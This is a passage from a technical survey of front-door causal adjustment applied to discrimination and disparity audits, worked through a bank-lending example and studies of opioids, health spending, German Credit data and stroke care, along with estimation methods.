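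Imagine that a clerk at the bank enters each applicant's birthplace into a scoring program, and that a loan officer later sees the score, meets the applicant and decides. M is now the score, and the intervening variable is the birthplace entered in the program. The formula gives the average outcome after setting that entry to a for everyone, provided that

- in the existing records, the entry always matches the applicant's real birthplace;
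- birthplace affects the score only through the entry;
- the entry affects the decision only through the score;
- no unrecorded cause links the score to birthplace or to the decision.

The formula remains valid here even if A affects Y directly, for example because the officer dislikes foreign accents. If favourable and unfavourable scores occur in the same proportions as long and short credit histories did, the formula again returns 0.60 and 0.40. The 0.60 now means that the bank would approve 60% of applicants if the clerk entered everyone as native-born. The bank could check this by changing the entry for a random selection of applicants, whereas nobody could check a claim about how the applicants' lives would have gone if they had been born elsewhere.

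This reading also applies when birthplace affects the applicant's job and the job affects both the score and the decision. The auditor adjusts for the job as recorded and asks what happens when the program treats a foreign-born applicant as a native with the same job, so only one job is involved. The effect of the intervening variable can be calculated in this case, but the effect as Fulcher and colleagues define it cannot.

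Wen and colleagues' main example is about opioid prescriptions, where A is chronic pain, M is taking prescribed opioids and Y is death within a set number of years. Nobody knows how to remove chronic pain. It can also shorten life through routes other than opioids, such as stress, so full mediation fails. The intervening variable is the doctor's perception of the pain. The formula then estimates mortality under a policy of telling doctors to prescribe as if the patient had no chronic pain.

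The data came from 12,037 participants in a United States health survey between 1999 and 2004, linked to death records. About 16% had chronic pain and 5% used opioids. The preferred method estimated that 8.55% would die within five years under the policy, 0.25 percentage points below the observed figure (95% interval 0.09 to 0.40). A simpler method based on weighting found no reduction (−0.03 points, from −0.55 to 0.49). The study also assumes that doctors' perceptions of pain, which nobody recorded, matched what patients told the survey. Wen and colleagues consider this reasonable because doctors can use tests such as nerve conduction studies, but patients do not report every pain to a doctor.

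Wen and colleagues also sketch an application to race. A is an applicant's race, the intervening variable is the race indicated on the job application, M is getting an interview, and Y is getting the job. U is the historical processes that affect both race and hiring. Among equally qualified people, the formula would give how many more would be hired if every application indicated a white applicant but interviewers still saw the applicant's real race. This separates discrimination in the selection for interview from discrimination afterwards, which is useful to an employer.

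But the example fits the conditions poorly. Every application in the records must indicate the applicant's race correctly, yet Wen and colleagues introduce the example with studies of applicants who delete signs of their race from their résumés. Race must also affect who gets an interview only through what the application indicates about race. Schools, addresses and previous jobs can differ by race, so the analyst would have to record and adjust for each one that affects who gets an interview.

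They find the Zanzibar analysis unclear for a related reason. If "risk category" means a woman's actual medical and social condition, nobody can say what changing it would involve. If it means the label the app displays, a programmer can change it, but then it has no hidden confounders. They suggest leaving the recommended place of delivery as it is and changing only the category the app uses to set the savings target.

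### Changing only the mediator

Perception of an attribute is a suitable cause to study when someone perceives the attribute at a definite moment. But a credit history or an education develops over decades, and no single perception produces it. Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson in 2014, and John Jackson and VanderWeele in 2018, proposed asking how much a gap between groups would shrink if the groups had the same distribution of a mediator, without considering a change in race.

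Park and colleagues illustrate the difference with education and heart health. The usual indirect effect depends on the education that a particular Black woman would have had if she had been born a white man. The alternative assigns each Black woman an education level drawn at random from those of white men with the same baseline characteristics. This requires only the recorded distribution of white men's education, and it does not depend on whether race is a cause.

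For the bank, this means giving foreign-born applicants long and short histories in the same proportions as native-born applicants. The foreign-born approval rate rises from 44% to 64%, while the native-born rate stays at 56%, so the gap changes from −12 points to +8. Averaging the two groups' rates gives 0.60 again, so this is another interpretation of the front-door formula.

The main condition is that, among people in the same group, no unrecorded cause links the mediator and the outcome. The difference in credit history between the groups need not be an effect of birthplace. In the bank's diagram, however, an unrecorded common cause of birthplace and credit history would still cause bias by making birthplace a collider.

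The remaining 8 points are again the 18 from family wealth minus the 10 from the officers' hostility. The method measures how much equal credit histories would change the gap, but it does not explain the rest of the gap.

### A study of health spending

Ou, He and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Racial Disparities in Healthcare Expenditures via Mediator Distribution Shifts*, apply this approach to people's annual health care costs in the United States. They use data on 20,789 adults in 2009 and 19,508 in 2016 from a national survey of medical spending, and make pairwise comparisons among Hispanic people and non-Hispanic white, Black and Asian people. White people had the highest median spending, $1,675 in 2009 and $2,094 in 2016, and Hispanic people had the lowest.

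The study defines the total disparity as the difference in average spending that remains after giving both groups the same distribution of age, sex, region, marital status and family poverty. It then changes one mediator at a time. Writing A=1 for the disadvantaged group and x for the characteristics just listed, the part attributable to a single mediator is

Σ_x P(x) Σ_m E[Y|A=1,m,x] [P(m|A=0,x) − P(m|A=1,x)].

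The method of Ou and colleagues uses only the disadvantaged group's outcomes, whereas the front-door formula averages over both groups. If a long credit history adds 30 points for the foreign-born and 45 for the native-born, the contribution of credit history is 0.4 × 30 = 12 points under their method and 0.4 × 37.5 = 15 points under the front-door formula.

The study examines four mediators in a fixed order: socioeconomic status, insurance, health behaviours such as smoking, and health. Equalising insurance, for example, leaves income and education unchanged but allows behaviour and health to change in response. The four contributions need not add up to the total, because each is measured by changing one mediator while the others keep the disadvantaged group's pattern.

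The largest gaps in both years were between white and Hispanic people. Socioeconomic status and health contributed most to the disparities, and health behaviours contributed very little. Insurance also mattered, particularly for Hispanic people. Part of the gap remained after accounting for these factors, especially in comparisons with white people. The data do not support the assumed order of the mediators over any other, but a plausible alternative order led to broadly the same conclusions.

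Ou and colleagues describe race as an index of social position and define the total disparity and its parts from recorded distributions alone, so the definitions need no causal assumption. They do not assume full mediation, and they leave open whether the remainder comes from biased treatment, unrecorded mediators or something else. Front-door adjustment tries to remove hidden confounding of race and spending, but Ou and colleagues leave it in the total disparity.

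The study may understate the role of socioeconomic status because it adjusts for family poverty as a stand-in for childhood conditions. An adult's family poverty also reflects current income, which the study treats as a mediator, so adjusting for poverty probably removes some of the difference that the socioeconomic component should measure.

A reader who takes the results as a forecast of what a policy would do must again make causal assumptions. Insured people in the survey spent nearly $1,400 more than uninsured people. If some insured people bought insurance because they expected to need treatment, for reasons the survey's health questions did not capture, extending insurance to others would raise spending by less than the comparison suggests. Front-door adjustment has the same weakness, with or without full mediation. *Proximal Identification and Estimation in Front-Door Causal Structures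 with Unobserved Confounding* (Guo, Wen and Shpitser, 2026) starts from the premise that mediators often share unrecorded causes with both the treatment and the outcome.

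## Finding and testing a mediator, and the German Credit study, 2022 to 2023

When one mediator fails the front-door criterion, another variable in the same data may still meet it. Pearl's criterion lets an analyst check a proposed set of mediators against a diagram but gives no way to find one. Trying every set soon becomes impractical, since 20 variables already form more than a million sets. *Finding and Listing Front-door Adjustment Sets* (Jeong, Tian and Bareinboim, 2022) gave the first algorithm that finds a valid set in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the diagram's size.

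### Searching a known diagram

Suppose the bank's files also contain each applicant's job and savings. Birthplace affects the job, the job affects credit history and savings, and both of these affect approval. Family wealth affects birthplace, savings and approval. The algorithm then proceeds as follows.

1. It removes every variable that has an open back-door path from A. Savings go, because of the path A ← U → savings. The job and credit history stay.
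2. It removes every variable that cannot belong to any set whose back-door paths to Y are all blocked by A. Credit history by itself has the open path credit history ← job → savings → Y. Adding the job to the set closes this path, so both variables stay.
3. It checks whether the remaining variables together intercept every directed path from A to Y. They do, because every such path goes through the job, and the algorithm returns the job and credit history.

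One check at the end is enough because every set that meets the two back-door conditions lies within the variables that remain. If a directed path avoids all of those variables, it also avoids every subset of them. In this diagram, the job alone would also be valid, but credit history alone would not. The analyst can tell the algorithm to include certain variables or leave out others, such as those that are private or expensive to collect.

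With n variables and m arrows, the running time grows as n³(n+m). *Linear-Time Algorithms for Front-Door Adjustment in Causal Graphs* (Wienöbst, van der Zander and Liśkiewicz, 2024) reduced this to n+m. No algorithm can do better in general, because reading the diagram already takes that long. For 100 variables and 300 arrows, the two expressions equal 400 million and 400.

Much of the time saved comes from the search for back-door paths to Y. Jeong and colleagues run a separate search for each variable, whereas Wienöbst and colleagues start at Y and explore the diagram once, visiting each variable at most twice. They rule out a variable if it has an open back-door path to Y and they have already ruled out every variable in between, because no addition to the set could close that path. In the example, credit history is kept because the job lies on its back-door path and has not been ruled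 out. If the job were missing from the files, credit history would be ruled out too.

A diagram may have many valid sets. If k separate chains lead from A to Y, each with two mediators, the analyst can use either mediator or both from each chain, which gives at least 3^k sets. No program can list them all quickly when k is large, so both algorithms limit the time between one set and the next. The limit is on the order of n⁴(n+m) for the algorithm by Jeong and colleagues and n(n+m) for the one by Wienöbst and colleagues.

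Jeong and colleagues' search always returns the largest valid set, which makes estimation harder because the front-door formula sums over every combination of mediator values. Ten yes-or-no mediators have 1,024 combinations. Wienöbst and colleagues therefore also give a linear-time algorithm that finds a valid set containing no smaller valid set. Dropping variables one by one from a larger valid set would not reliably find one, because the sets in between may be invalid. In one of their diagrams, a set of three variables is valid and one of those variables is valid alone, but no pair is.

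These algorithms take the diagram as given. If the analyst has wrongly left out an arrow from birthplace to approval, the algorithms will return a set that is valid only for the wrong diagram.

### An equality that holds after reweighting

Such an omission cannot be detected from records of A, M and Y alone, as the case of the hostile officers showed. Any table of these variables fits the front-door diagram, because a hidden trait that coincides with birthplace could explain any difference between the groups at a given credit history.

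Bhattacharya and Nabi (2022), in *On Testability of the Front-Door Model via Verma Constraints*, obtain a test by adding a recorded variable Z, which they call an anchor. Z must not be an effect of A. It must be associated with A, and also with Y among people who have the same A and M. If Z has no direct effect on Y and shares no unrecorded cause with it, the front-door conditions imply that

Σ_a P(a|z) P(y|z,a,m)

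has the same value for every z. This is a Verma constraint, an equality that appears only after the analyst reweights the data. The sum is the outcome rate that people with Z=z would have if someone set M to m for everyone. Z could then influence Y only through A, and A could influence Y only through M, which no longer varies.

Suppose the bank's files show whether an applicant came of age when immigration rules were loose (Z=1) or strict (Z=0). Half the applicants belong to each generation. Loose rules raise the share of foreign-born applicants by 20 percentage points, whether or not the family is wealthy, and affect nothing else. The figures for applicants with a long credit history are as follows.

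| | Loose rules | Strict rules |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the generation born abroad | 60% | 40% |
| Approval rate, born abroad | 87.5% | 91.25% |
| Approval rate, born in the country | 68.75% | 72.5% |
| The sum above | 80% | 80% |

Within each group, the approval rates differ between the generations, because people who migrated despite strict rules are more often wealthy. After weighting, the difference disappears. With the hostile officers, the sums become 74% and 76%, so the equality no longer holds.

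The test is informative but limited. In 1,000 files, chance alone would often produce a difference as large as 2 points. The equality can also fail for more than one reason. If the officers ignored birthplace but favoured one generation over the other, the sums would differ even though the front-door formula would still be correct when applied within each generation.

The equality can also be misleading, because it can hold by coincidence. If the hostile officers also gave the loose-rules generation a bonus of 2 points, both sums would be 76%. Bhattacharya and Nabi rule out such coincidences by assuming faithfulness, meaning that independences in the data come from the structure of the diagram and not from effects that happen to cancel. They prove that if this assumption holds and M is a mediator, the equality guarantees identification.

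The analyst weights each record by 1/P(m|a,z), or by a more stable version, and checks whether Z still helps to predict Y once M is known. Another version of the test calculates the weights from models of A and Y. Bhattacharya and Nabi simulated data from two diagrams that meet the conditions and two that do not. As the samples grew, the valid diagrams soon passed about 95% of the time, and the invalid ones passed less and less often. With 5,000 records, the average bias was 0.04 for valid diagrams that passed and 0.28 for invalid ones that passed.

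They also applied the test to the Framingham heart study, with smoking as A, hypertension as M, coronary heart disease as Y and earlier hypertension as Z. The test found no violation (p=0.5), and they estimated that smoking raises the risk of heart disease by 1.4 percentage points (95% interval 0.5 to 2.1). But smoking also promotes blood clots and damages arteries without raising blood pressure, so full mediation is hard to believe. The high p-value is probably due more to the test's low power than to a valid mediator. It means only that the data gave no clear evidence against the equality.

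An auditor who has a good anchor may not need front-door adjustment. In the bank example, Z affects approval only through birthplace, so Z is a valid instrument. The approval rate is 53% in the loose-rules generation and 57% in the other, and dividing this difference by the 20-point difference in birthplace gives −0.04/0.20 = −0.20. With hostile officers, the same calculation gives −0.06/0.20 = −0.30, the true total effect including the direct part. In general, this method requires a further assumption, such as that the effect of A does not vary with unrecorded characteristics.

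The R package flexCausal (2026) checks whether back-door adjustment or an extended front-door formula identifies the effect in a given diagram. It also reports whether the diagram implies any equality constraints that an analyst could test. For sensitive attributes, finding an anchor is harder than running these checks, because few recorded variables precede such attributes.

### A list of direct effects in place of a diagram

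In *Front-door Adjustment Beyond Markov Equivalence with Limited Graph Knowledge*, Abhin Shah, Karthikeyan Shanmugam and Murat Kocaoglu look for testable conditions among variables that come after the attribute. Their method does not need the whole diagram, but it assumes that

- A affects Y, directly or indirectly;
- A and Y share an unrecorded confounder;
- the analyst knows every variable that A affects directly, and the data contain all of them.

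B denotes these direct effects, the children of A in the diagram. The method searches the other recorded variables for a set S, with parts S₁ and S₂, that meets the following conditions.

| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| B is independent of Y given A and S | Among people with the same A and S, B does not help to predict Y |
| S₁ is independent of A | S₁ has the same distribution in both groups |
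| S₂ is independent of A given B and S₁ | Any association between S₂ and A disappears among people with the same B and S₁ |

Suppose birthplace directly affects only the job, the job affects credit history, and credit history affects approval. Health, which is unrelated to birthplace, affects both the job and approval. Then B is the job, S₁ is health and S₂ is credit history. The job alone would not be a valid mediator, because health confounds it with approval.

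Shah and colleagues prove that if all the conditions hold, the front-door formula gives the total effect with either S, or B and S₁ together, in place of M.

The proof uses U, the unobserved confounder of birthplace (A) and approval (Y), to rule out a confounder of birthplace and the job. If an unrecorded V affected both birthplace and the job, comparing people with the same birthplace would open the path job ← V → A ← U → Y, and the job would help to predict approval. If the data show no such association, V cannot exist. Without U, the path would not reach Y and V would go undetected. Shah and colleagues give an example of this in which the conditions hold but the formula is wrong. Like Bhattacharya and Nabi, they assume faithfulness.

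The independence of B and Y alone guarantees that the effect is identified. But different diagrams that satisfy this independence require different formulas, and the conditions on S₁ and S₂ ensure that the front-door formula is the right one. In a simulation where only the independence of B and Y held, the front-door formula was wrong by 0.38 on average, even with 50,000 records.

### What the independence tests miss

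None of the tests can detect a direct effect of A on Y. The test that involves Y compares people with the same A, and a direct effect changes the outcome for all of them in the same way. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that Y would then be a direct effect of A, so the analyst's list of direct effects has to rule this out.

Suppose birthplace affects credit history only through the job, and the loan officers are hostile as before. An auditor who lists the job as the only direct effect will find that every independence holds, even in unlimited data. Comparing the two formulas won't reveal the error either, because both miss the same 10 points.

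The same can happen when the list omits a mediator. If birthplace also affected approval through an address unrelated to the job or credit history, the tests would pass and both formulas would leave out the effect of the address. The tests catch some mistakes, such as an omitted variable through which A affects S₂, but they cannot establish that the list is complete, so full mediation remains an assumption, as it was for Pearl.

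### How often a valid set exists

To see how often the conditions can hold, Shah and colleagues generated random diagrams and checked each one directly, without simulating any data. They chose a variable A whose shortest directed path to Y had at least three arrows, though in further experiments they allowed paths of two. They always included a hidden common cause of A and Y. The table gives the number of successes among 100 diagrams in which most variables had two recorded causes on average.

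| Recorded variables | Hidden common causes, on average | At least three arrows | At least two arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | none added beyond A and Y | 43 | 6 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 23 | 3 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 6 | 1 |
| 15 | none added beyond A and Y | 27 | 11 |
| 15 | 3.5 | 18 | 5 |
| 15 | 7 | 9 | 1 |

Valid sets were even rarer in denser diagrams. With 15 variables and four causes each, the success rate under the more favourable choice of A was 4 in 100 without extra hidden causes and zero with them. An established algorithm that uses only the independences in the data, without a list of direct effects, never succeeded in these experiments.

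The numbers drop in the last column because the method fails whenever a direct effect of A is also a direct cause of Y. Such a variable helps predict Y no matter what else the analyst holds fixed. Credit history in the original lending example and tar in Pearl's smoking example are both variables of this kind, so the method cannot confirm even the standard front-door diagram. It needs a longer chain, with recorded variables between the direct effects of A and Y.

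With real data, the algorithm tries each candidate set and accepts it if every independence test gives a p-value above a threshold. It calculates both formulas for each accepted set, averages the results over the sets, and repeats the process with different training and test splits. The number of candidate sets grows exponentially with the number of variables, so in practice the analyst limits the size of the sets. In the random diagrams, limiting sets to five variables excluded almost no valid ones.

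Shah and colleagues also simulated data from the six diagrams that had a valid set despite many hidden causes. They compared their method with a simpler one that uses all the direct effects of A as the mediator. The errors were similar with 100 records, but with 1,000 or 10,000 their method was much more accurate.

### The German Credit data

The German Credit dataset, a standard test case in fairness research, describes 1,000 loans that a bank in southern Germany made between 1973 and 1975. Shah and colleagues used it to estimate the total effect of age on credit risk, dividing the borrowers into those aged 25 or under and those over 25.

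Good or bad credit here means that the borrower did or did not comply with the contract, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version of the data. The label is not a decision by the bank. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) points out that the data cover only people the bank had already judged creditworthy. The analysis therefore concerns whether age affects repayment among accepted borrowers, and it cannot show whether the bank unfairly turned away young applicants.

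*Joint Optimization of AI Fairness and Utility* (2020) reports that the 190 younger borrowers are 21% less likely than the others to have good credit. Since 700 of the 1,000 loans are good, about 58% of the younger borrowers and 73% of the older ones have good credit, a large raw gap of 15 points. The choice of age cut-off enlarges the gap. *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (2021) attributes the cut-off of 25 to Kamiran and Calders, who found in 2009 that the difference between age groups was greatest there.

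Shah and colleagues tried two lists of the direct effects of age, and allowed S to contain at most three variables.

| | List with job | List without job |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effects of age (B) | Dependents, savings, job | Dependents, savings |
| S₁ | Purpose of the loan, foreign-worker status | Purpose of the loan, checking account status |
| S₂ | Instalment plans with other lenders | Instalment plans with other lenders |
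| Estimate using S | 0.0125 ± 0.0011 | 0.0084 ± 0.0008 |
| Estimate using B and S₁ | 0.0105 ± 0.0018 | −0.0046 ± 0.0021 |

The two formulas nearly agree when the list includes job, but their estimates have opposite signs when it doesn't. Shah and colleagues conclude that the list without job is wrong and that age probably affects a person's job directly, which they note fits intuition.

The German Credit study does not state whether good or bad credit is coded as 1, or which age group is A=1, so the direction of the effect is unclear. The usual coding, which the fairness software AIF360 describes, is 1 for good credit and 2 for bad, so a higher number would mean worse credit. Whatever the coding, the estimates are close to one percentage point or less, compared with a raw gap of 15 points.

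The paper also doesn't define its ± figures. Since the algorithm averages over 100 divisions of the same 1,000 people, they probably describe how much the estimate varies between divisions. An auditor would want to know how much it would vary with another 1,000 people, which is likely to be more. Suppose S were a single yes-or-no variable that applied to 20% of borrowers and changed the chance of good credit by 20 percentage points. With groups of 190 and 810, the estimated difference between the groups in how common S is would have a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points. This alone would give the estimated effect of age a standard error of 0.0064, three times the largest ± figure in the table.

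Sampling error on this scale could explain the change of sign even if the list contains no mistakes. A raw comparison shows similar variation. The programming notebook *tutorial credit scoring* reports an age gap of 17 points in a training sample from the same data. This differs by 2 points from the gap in the full dataset, and that difference is larger than any of the estimated effects.

Agreement does not validate the list that includes job, even if the disagreement counts against the list without it. The dataset also records how long borrowers have worked for their current employer and how long they have lived at their address. Age directly limits both, since a 22-year-old cannot have spent ten years in the same job as an adult. The intuition for putting job on the list applies to these variables too. Kanubala, Valera and Gupta, in *Fairness Beyond Binary Decisions*, add that the lender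 partly decides the amount and duration of a loan, and that these decisions may themselves be discriminatory. If the bank offered young people different terms, those terms would be another direct effect of age that could influence repayment.

The independences are also doubtful. The list with job requires that savings and job do not help predict repayment among people with the same age group, loan purpose, foreign-worker status and other instalment plans. But lenders ask about savings and employment because they expect them to predict repayment. Shah and colleagues recognise that the tests may accept an independence by chance with only 1,000 records. They therefore repeated the tests on 100 random samples, each half the size of the training data, and chose the set with the highest median p-value. However, real associations are harder to detect in smaller samples, so this procedure may favour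 sets whose violations the tests miss.

If the estimates were right, about 14 of the 15 points would be due to unrecorded common causes of age and repayment. Such causes are hard to think of, because among people who borrowed within the same three years, age is nearly the same thing as year of birth. More likely, age affects repayment in ways that bypass the listed variables, which the formulas would miss. The selection of borrowers may also contribute. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, the compilers heavily oversampled bad loans, and neither formula corrects for selection that depends on the outcome.

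The repository also reports severe errors in the descriptions of the codes in the older, widely used version of the data, which Shah and colleagues cite. Mislabelled categories would not change whether variables are calculated to be independent, but they could mislead an analyst who uses the variables' meanings to decide which ones age affects. Nobody knows the true effect of age in these data, so the analysis shows how to apply the method but cannot confirm that its answer is correct.

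### No valid set in the Adult data

Shah and colleagues repeated the analysis on the Adult census data, with sex as A and an income above $50,000 as Y. They first listed relationship status as the only direct effect of sex and then added occupation. In both cases the algorithm found no set that made the listed variables independent of income, so it gave no estimate. They suggest that every recorded variable that sex affects may be a direct effect, which would leave nothing suitable for S₂.

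Another possible reason the algorithm accepted a set in the German data is that 1,000 borrowers were too few for a test to reject it. The Adult dataset has tens of thousands of records, enough to detect weak associations that a test would miss in the smaller sample.

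## Estimating the formula from limited data, 2018 to 2026

The number of records limits the estimate as well as the tests. The plug-in estimator, the simplest way to calculate the front-door formula, replaces each probability with the matching proportion in the data. The bank's figures came from this estimator. If the 1,000 files are a random sample of the bank's decisions, the estimate of −0.20 has a standard error of about 0.018 and a 95% interval from −0.24 to −0.16.

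### When counting stops working

Counting works for the bank because birthplace and credit history have only four combinations, and the smallest group contains 150 applicants. With ten yes-or-no mediators, the formula needs 2,048 approval rates, more than the bank has applicants. With a continuous mediator such as income, hardly any two applicants share a value. The analyst then has to fit statistical models of P(m|a) and P(y|m,a), and a wrong model can bias the estimate no matter how many applicants there are.

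Positivity can also nearly fail. Suppose that only 10 of the 500 foreign-born applicants had a long credit history, and that the bank were otherwise the same. The total effect would be −0.68 × 0.5 = −0.34. Refusing one more of those ten people would move the estimate by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 0.13 points for one decision among the original 150. The standard error would roughly double, to 0.039, and three quarters of the variance would come from those ten people, or 1% of the files.

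A fitted model can hide this problem. If the analyst assumes that a long history adds the same number of points in both groups, the standard error looks small again, but only because the model uses data on the native-born to estimate the effect for the foreign-born.

### Correcting the plug-in estimate

Fulcher and colleagues describe several estimators that need different models. One needs only a model of the mediator. It multiplies each outcome by P(M|a)/P(M|A) and averages the results. To find the approval rate if everyone had been born abroad, it counts each foreign-born applicant once, each native-born applicant with a long history 0.3/0.7 = 0.43 times, and each native-born applicant with a short history 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 times. The weighted native-born group then has the same mix of credit histories as the foreign-born group, and the result is 0.45, as before. Another estimator averages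 the inner sums over the people in group a. It needs models of the outcome and the attribute but not the mediator.

Their doubly robust estimator combines these ideas. It uses the influence function, which describes how much an estimate would change if records of a given kind became slightly more common. Write μ(m,a′) for the modelled approval rate, ξ(m) for the inner sum, θ for the plug-in estimate, and η(a′) for the approval rate of group a′ if it had the credit histories of group a. The estimate is the average over all applicants of

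[P(M|a)/P(M|A)] × [Y − μ(M,A)] + [1(A=a)/P(a)] × [ξ(M) − θ] + η(A),

where 1(A=a) is 1 for people in group a and 0 for everyone else.

- The averaging term, η(A), gives the plug-in estimate.
- The mediator correction, in the middle, compares the credit histories that people in group a really have with those the model predicted for them.
- The outcome correction, at the front, is the reweighted difference between the bank's decisions and the modelled approval rates.

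If the files contain covariates, every quantity also depends on them.

The following table shows the corrections applied to the bank's data when the approval model, the mediator model, or both are wrong. The wrong approval model predicts a 50% chance of approval for everyone, and the wrong mediator model predicts that half of each group has a long history.

| Wrong model | Setting | Averaging term | Mediator correction | Outcome correction | Estimate |
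|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | do(A=1) | 0.50 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| Approval | do(A=0) | 0.50 | 0 | +0.15 | 0.65 |
| Mediator | do(A=1) | 0.55 | −0.10 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Mediator | do(A=0) | 0.55 | +0.10 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Both | do(A=1) | 0.50 | 0 | +0.05 | 0.55 |
| Both | do(A=0) | 0.50 | 0 | +0.05 | 0.55 |

The plug-in estimator would find no effect in any of these cases. The corrected estimator recovers −0.20 when one model is wrong but not when both are. It converges on the right value if the mediator model is correct or if the outcome and attribute models are both correct. This property, called double robustness, protects only against errors in the statistical models. At the bank with hostile officers, the estimator can converge on −0.20 even when every model is correct, although the total effect is −0.30.

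### One-step and targeted estimators

Fulcher and colleagues used simple parametric models. Guo, Benkeser and Nabi (2023), in *Flexible Nonparametric Inference for Causal Effects under the Front-Door Model*, worked out when machine learning can take their place. What makes this possible is that the errors of the models multiply. Apart from ordinary sampling error, the error of the estimate is at most a constant times

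(mediator error) × (outcome error + attribute error).

A flexible method's error may shrink slowly, in proportion to one over the fourth root of the number of records. With 10,000 records, that error is on the order of 0.1, but the product of two such errors is on the order of 0.01, the same as the sampling error. If the errors shrink slightly faster than this, the usual confidence intervals are valid.

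Flexible methods can also overfit, so the analyst fits the models on part of the data, evaluates the formula on the rest, and then rotates the parts. This is called cross-fitting. In a simulation with random forests, a binary mediator and 2,000 records, the 95% intervals of one estimator contained the true effect 8% of the time without cross-fitting and 90% of the time with it.

The estimator in the table above is called one-step because it adds the correction to the plug-in estimate once. It can produce impossible values, such as an approval rate above 100%. A targeted estimator instead adjusts the fitted models slightly until the average correction is close to zero, then plugs them into the formula. For a yes-or-no mediator, the procedure alternates between adjusting the attribute model and the mediator model, because adjusting one changes the adjustment the other needs. It then shifts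 the outcome model once.

Guo and colleagues also avoid modelling the mediator's distribution, which is hard when there are many mediators. The sum over m becomes a regression: the analyst calculates ξ(M) for each person in group a and predicts it from the covariates. For the weights, Bayes' theorem gives

P(M|a)/P(M|A) = [P(a|M)/P(A|M)] × [P(A)/P(a)],

so the analyst only has to predict which group a person belongs to. A native-born applicant with a short history gets the weight 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 again. This works for any number and mixture of mediators, but the version that relies entirely on regressions is slightly less robust, because it always needs a correct outcome or attribute model.

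This version also reveals a problem for discrimination audits. Adding mediators makes full mediation more plausible, but schools, addresses and work histories together may predict race very well. If a person has a 99% chance of belonging to the other group given their mediators, and the groups are equally large, that person's weight is 99. An auditor should check these predicted probabilities before trusting the estimate.

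### Simulations and two applications

Guo and colleagues studied weak overlap by simulating data in which a recorded covariate almost determined the treatment for some people. The table gives the standard deviation of the estimates over 1,000 repetitions.

| Mediators | Records | One-step | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, yes or no | 500 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| One, yes or no | 2,000 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
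| Two continuous, weights estimated directly | 500 | 5.10 | 0.61 |
| Two continuous, weights estimated directly | 2,000 | 0.98 | 0.32 |
| Two continuous, regressions only | 500 | 1.45 | 0.50 |
| Two continuous, regressions only | 2,000 | 0.49 | 0.28 |

The targeted estimates varied much less, but their 95% intervals contained the true effect only 91% of the time with the yes-or-no mediator and 500 records.

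In another simulation, the models omitted interactions that were present in the data. With a continuous mediator, the intervals from the regression-based targeted estimator contained the true effect 85% of the time with 500 records but only 60% with 2,000, because they narrowed around a wrong value. With a combination of machine-learning methods, coverage was about 92% at both sample sizes.

Misspecified models can also make the test of the front-door conditions give wrong results. With 10,000 records and misspecified models, the version of Bhattacharya and Nabi's test that weights by a mediator model rejected two valid diagrams at least 97% of the time. Guo and colleagues' doubly robust test rejected the same diagrams 3% and 6.5% of the time, and it detected two kinds of violation in 80% and 100% of the samples. This test works only if the mediator and the anchor each take a few distinct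 values.

An anchor that passes can also make the estimate more precise. The front-door conditions then give several formulas for the same effect, and combining them reduced the variance by a factor of 1.7 in one simulation. With a continuous anchor, a well-chosen average reduced it by a factor of 7, as much as collecting seven times as many records would. *Toward a Semiparametric Efficiency Theory under Equality Constraints in Nested Markov Models* (2026) characterises the most precise estimator possible with this extra information. For mediators measured repeatedly, such as a credit score that changes each year, *Nonparametric efficient estimation of the longitudinal front-door functional* adds a correction at each time point.

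Guo and colleagues applied their estimators to 768 stroke patients in Berlin, 588 of whom received care from an ambulance equipped to treat strokes. The mediators were whether a patient received a clot-dissolving drug and how soon. The outcome was disability after three months, from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). The targeted estimate of the ambulance's effect was −0.07 (95% interval −0.46 to 0.32), too imprecise to show a benefit. For the patients who received the ambulance, the one-step estimate was −0.20 (−0.39 to −0.01) and the targeted estimate was −0.17 (−0.41 to 0.07). Only the one-step estimate is statistically significant, although the two estimators are equally valid in theory.

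Their other application resembles a discrimination audit more closely, because the effect unfolds over decades. It follows 634 people from Jyväskylä, Finland, who were born between 1964 and 1968. The treatment is above-median school marks in sixth grade, the mediators are eight variables describing education and career, and the outcome is annual income in 2002. The targeted estimate was €3,239 (€725 to €5,753). Guo and colleagues had no anchor to test the conditions, and they note that without full mediation the estimate covers only the effect through the eight mediators. Even that reading is doubtful, because ability affects both marks and later education, and the analysis adjusts for it only through a language test taken in early childhood.

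### Effects that differ between people

An average can hide a subgroup that fares much worse. Jung (2025), in *Debiased Front-Door Learners for Heterogeneous Effects*, estimates how the front-door effect varies with recorded characteristics c, such as age. For a yes-or-no mediator, the effect among people with characteristics c is a product:

τ(c) = b(c) × γ(c).

Here b(c) is the effect of A on M among these people, and γ(c) is the effect of M on Y among them, averaged over the groups defined by A.

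The FD-DR-Learner calculates the one-step expression for each person at a=1 and at a=0, then uses c to predict the difference between the two values. The FD-R-Learner estimates b(c) and γ(c) separately and multiplies them. To estimate b(c), it predicts M and A from c, then relates the errors of the two predictions. It estimates γ(c), the effect of M on Y, in a similar way.

The product would be useful in an audit. Suppose the effect of birthplace on loan approval is −0.30 for applicants under 35 and −0.10 for older ones. Young newcomers may be further behind in credit history, so that b is −0.6 for the young and −0.2 for the old, while a long history adds 50 percentage points to the chance of approval at every age. Or b may be −0.4 at every age, while the bank gives a long history three times as much weight for young applicants, adding 75 points instead of 25. The bank itself creates the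 difference between the age groups only in the second case.

Jung shows that the FD-DR-Learner's average squared error is at most twice the error of the final regression plus twice the squared bias from the underlying models. That bias can be a product of model errors, as in the one-step estimator. For the FD-R-Learner, the bound is a sum of errors from each stage, so the analyst must know how fast each stage learns to work out how fast the total error shrinks. Both results require that no combination of characteristics, attribute and mediator be too rare. In Jung's simulations with weak overlap, the FD-R-Learner stayed stable, the FD-DR-Learner became noisy because of its weights, and the plug-in estimator deteriorated badly.

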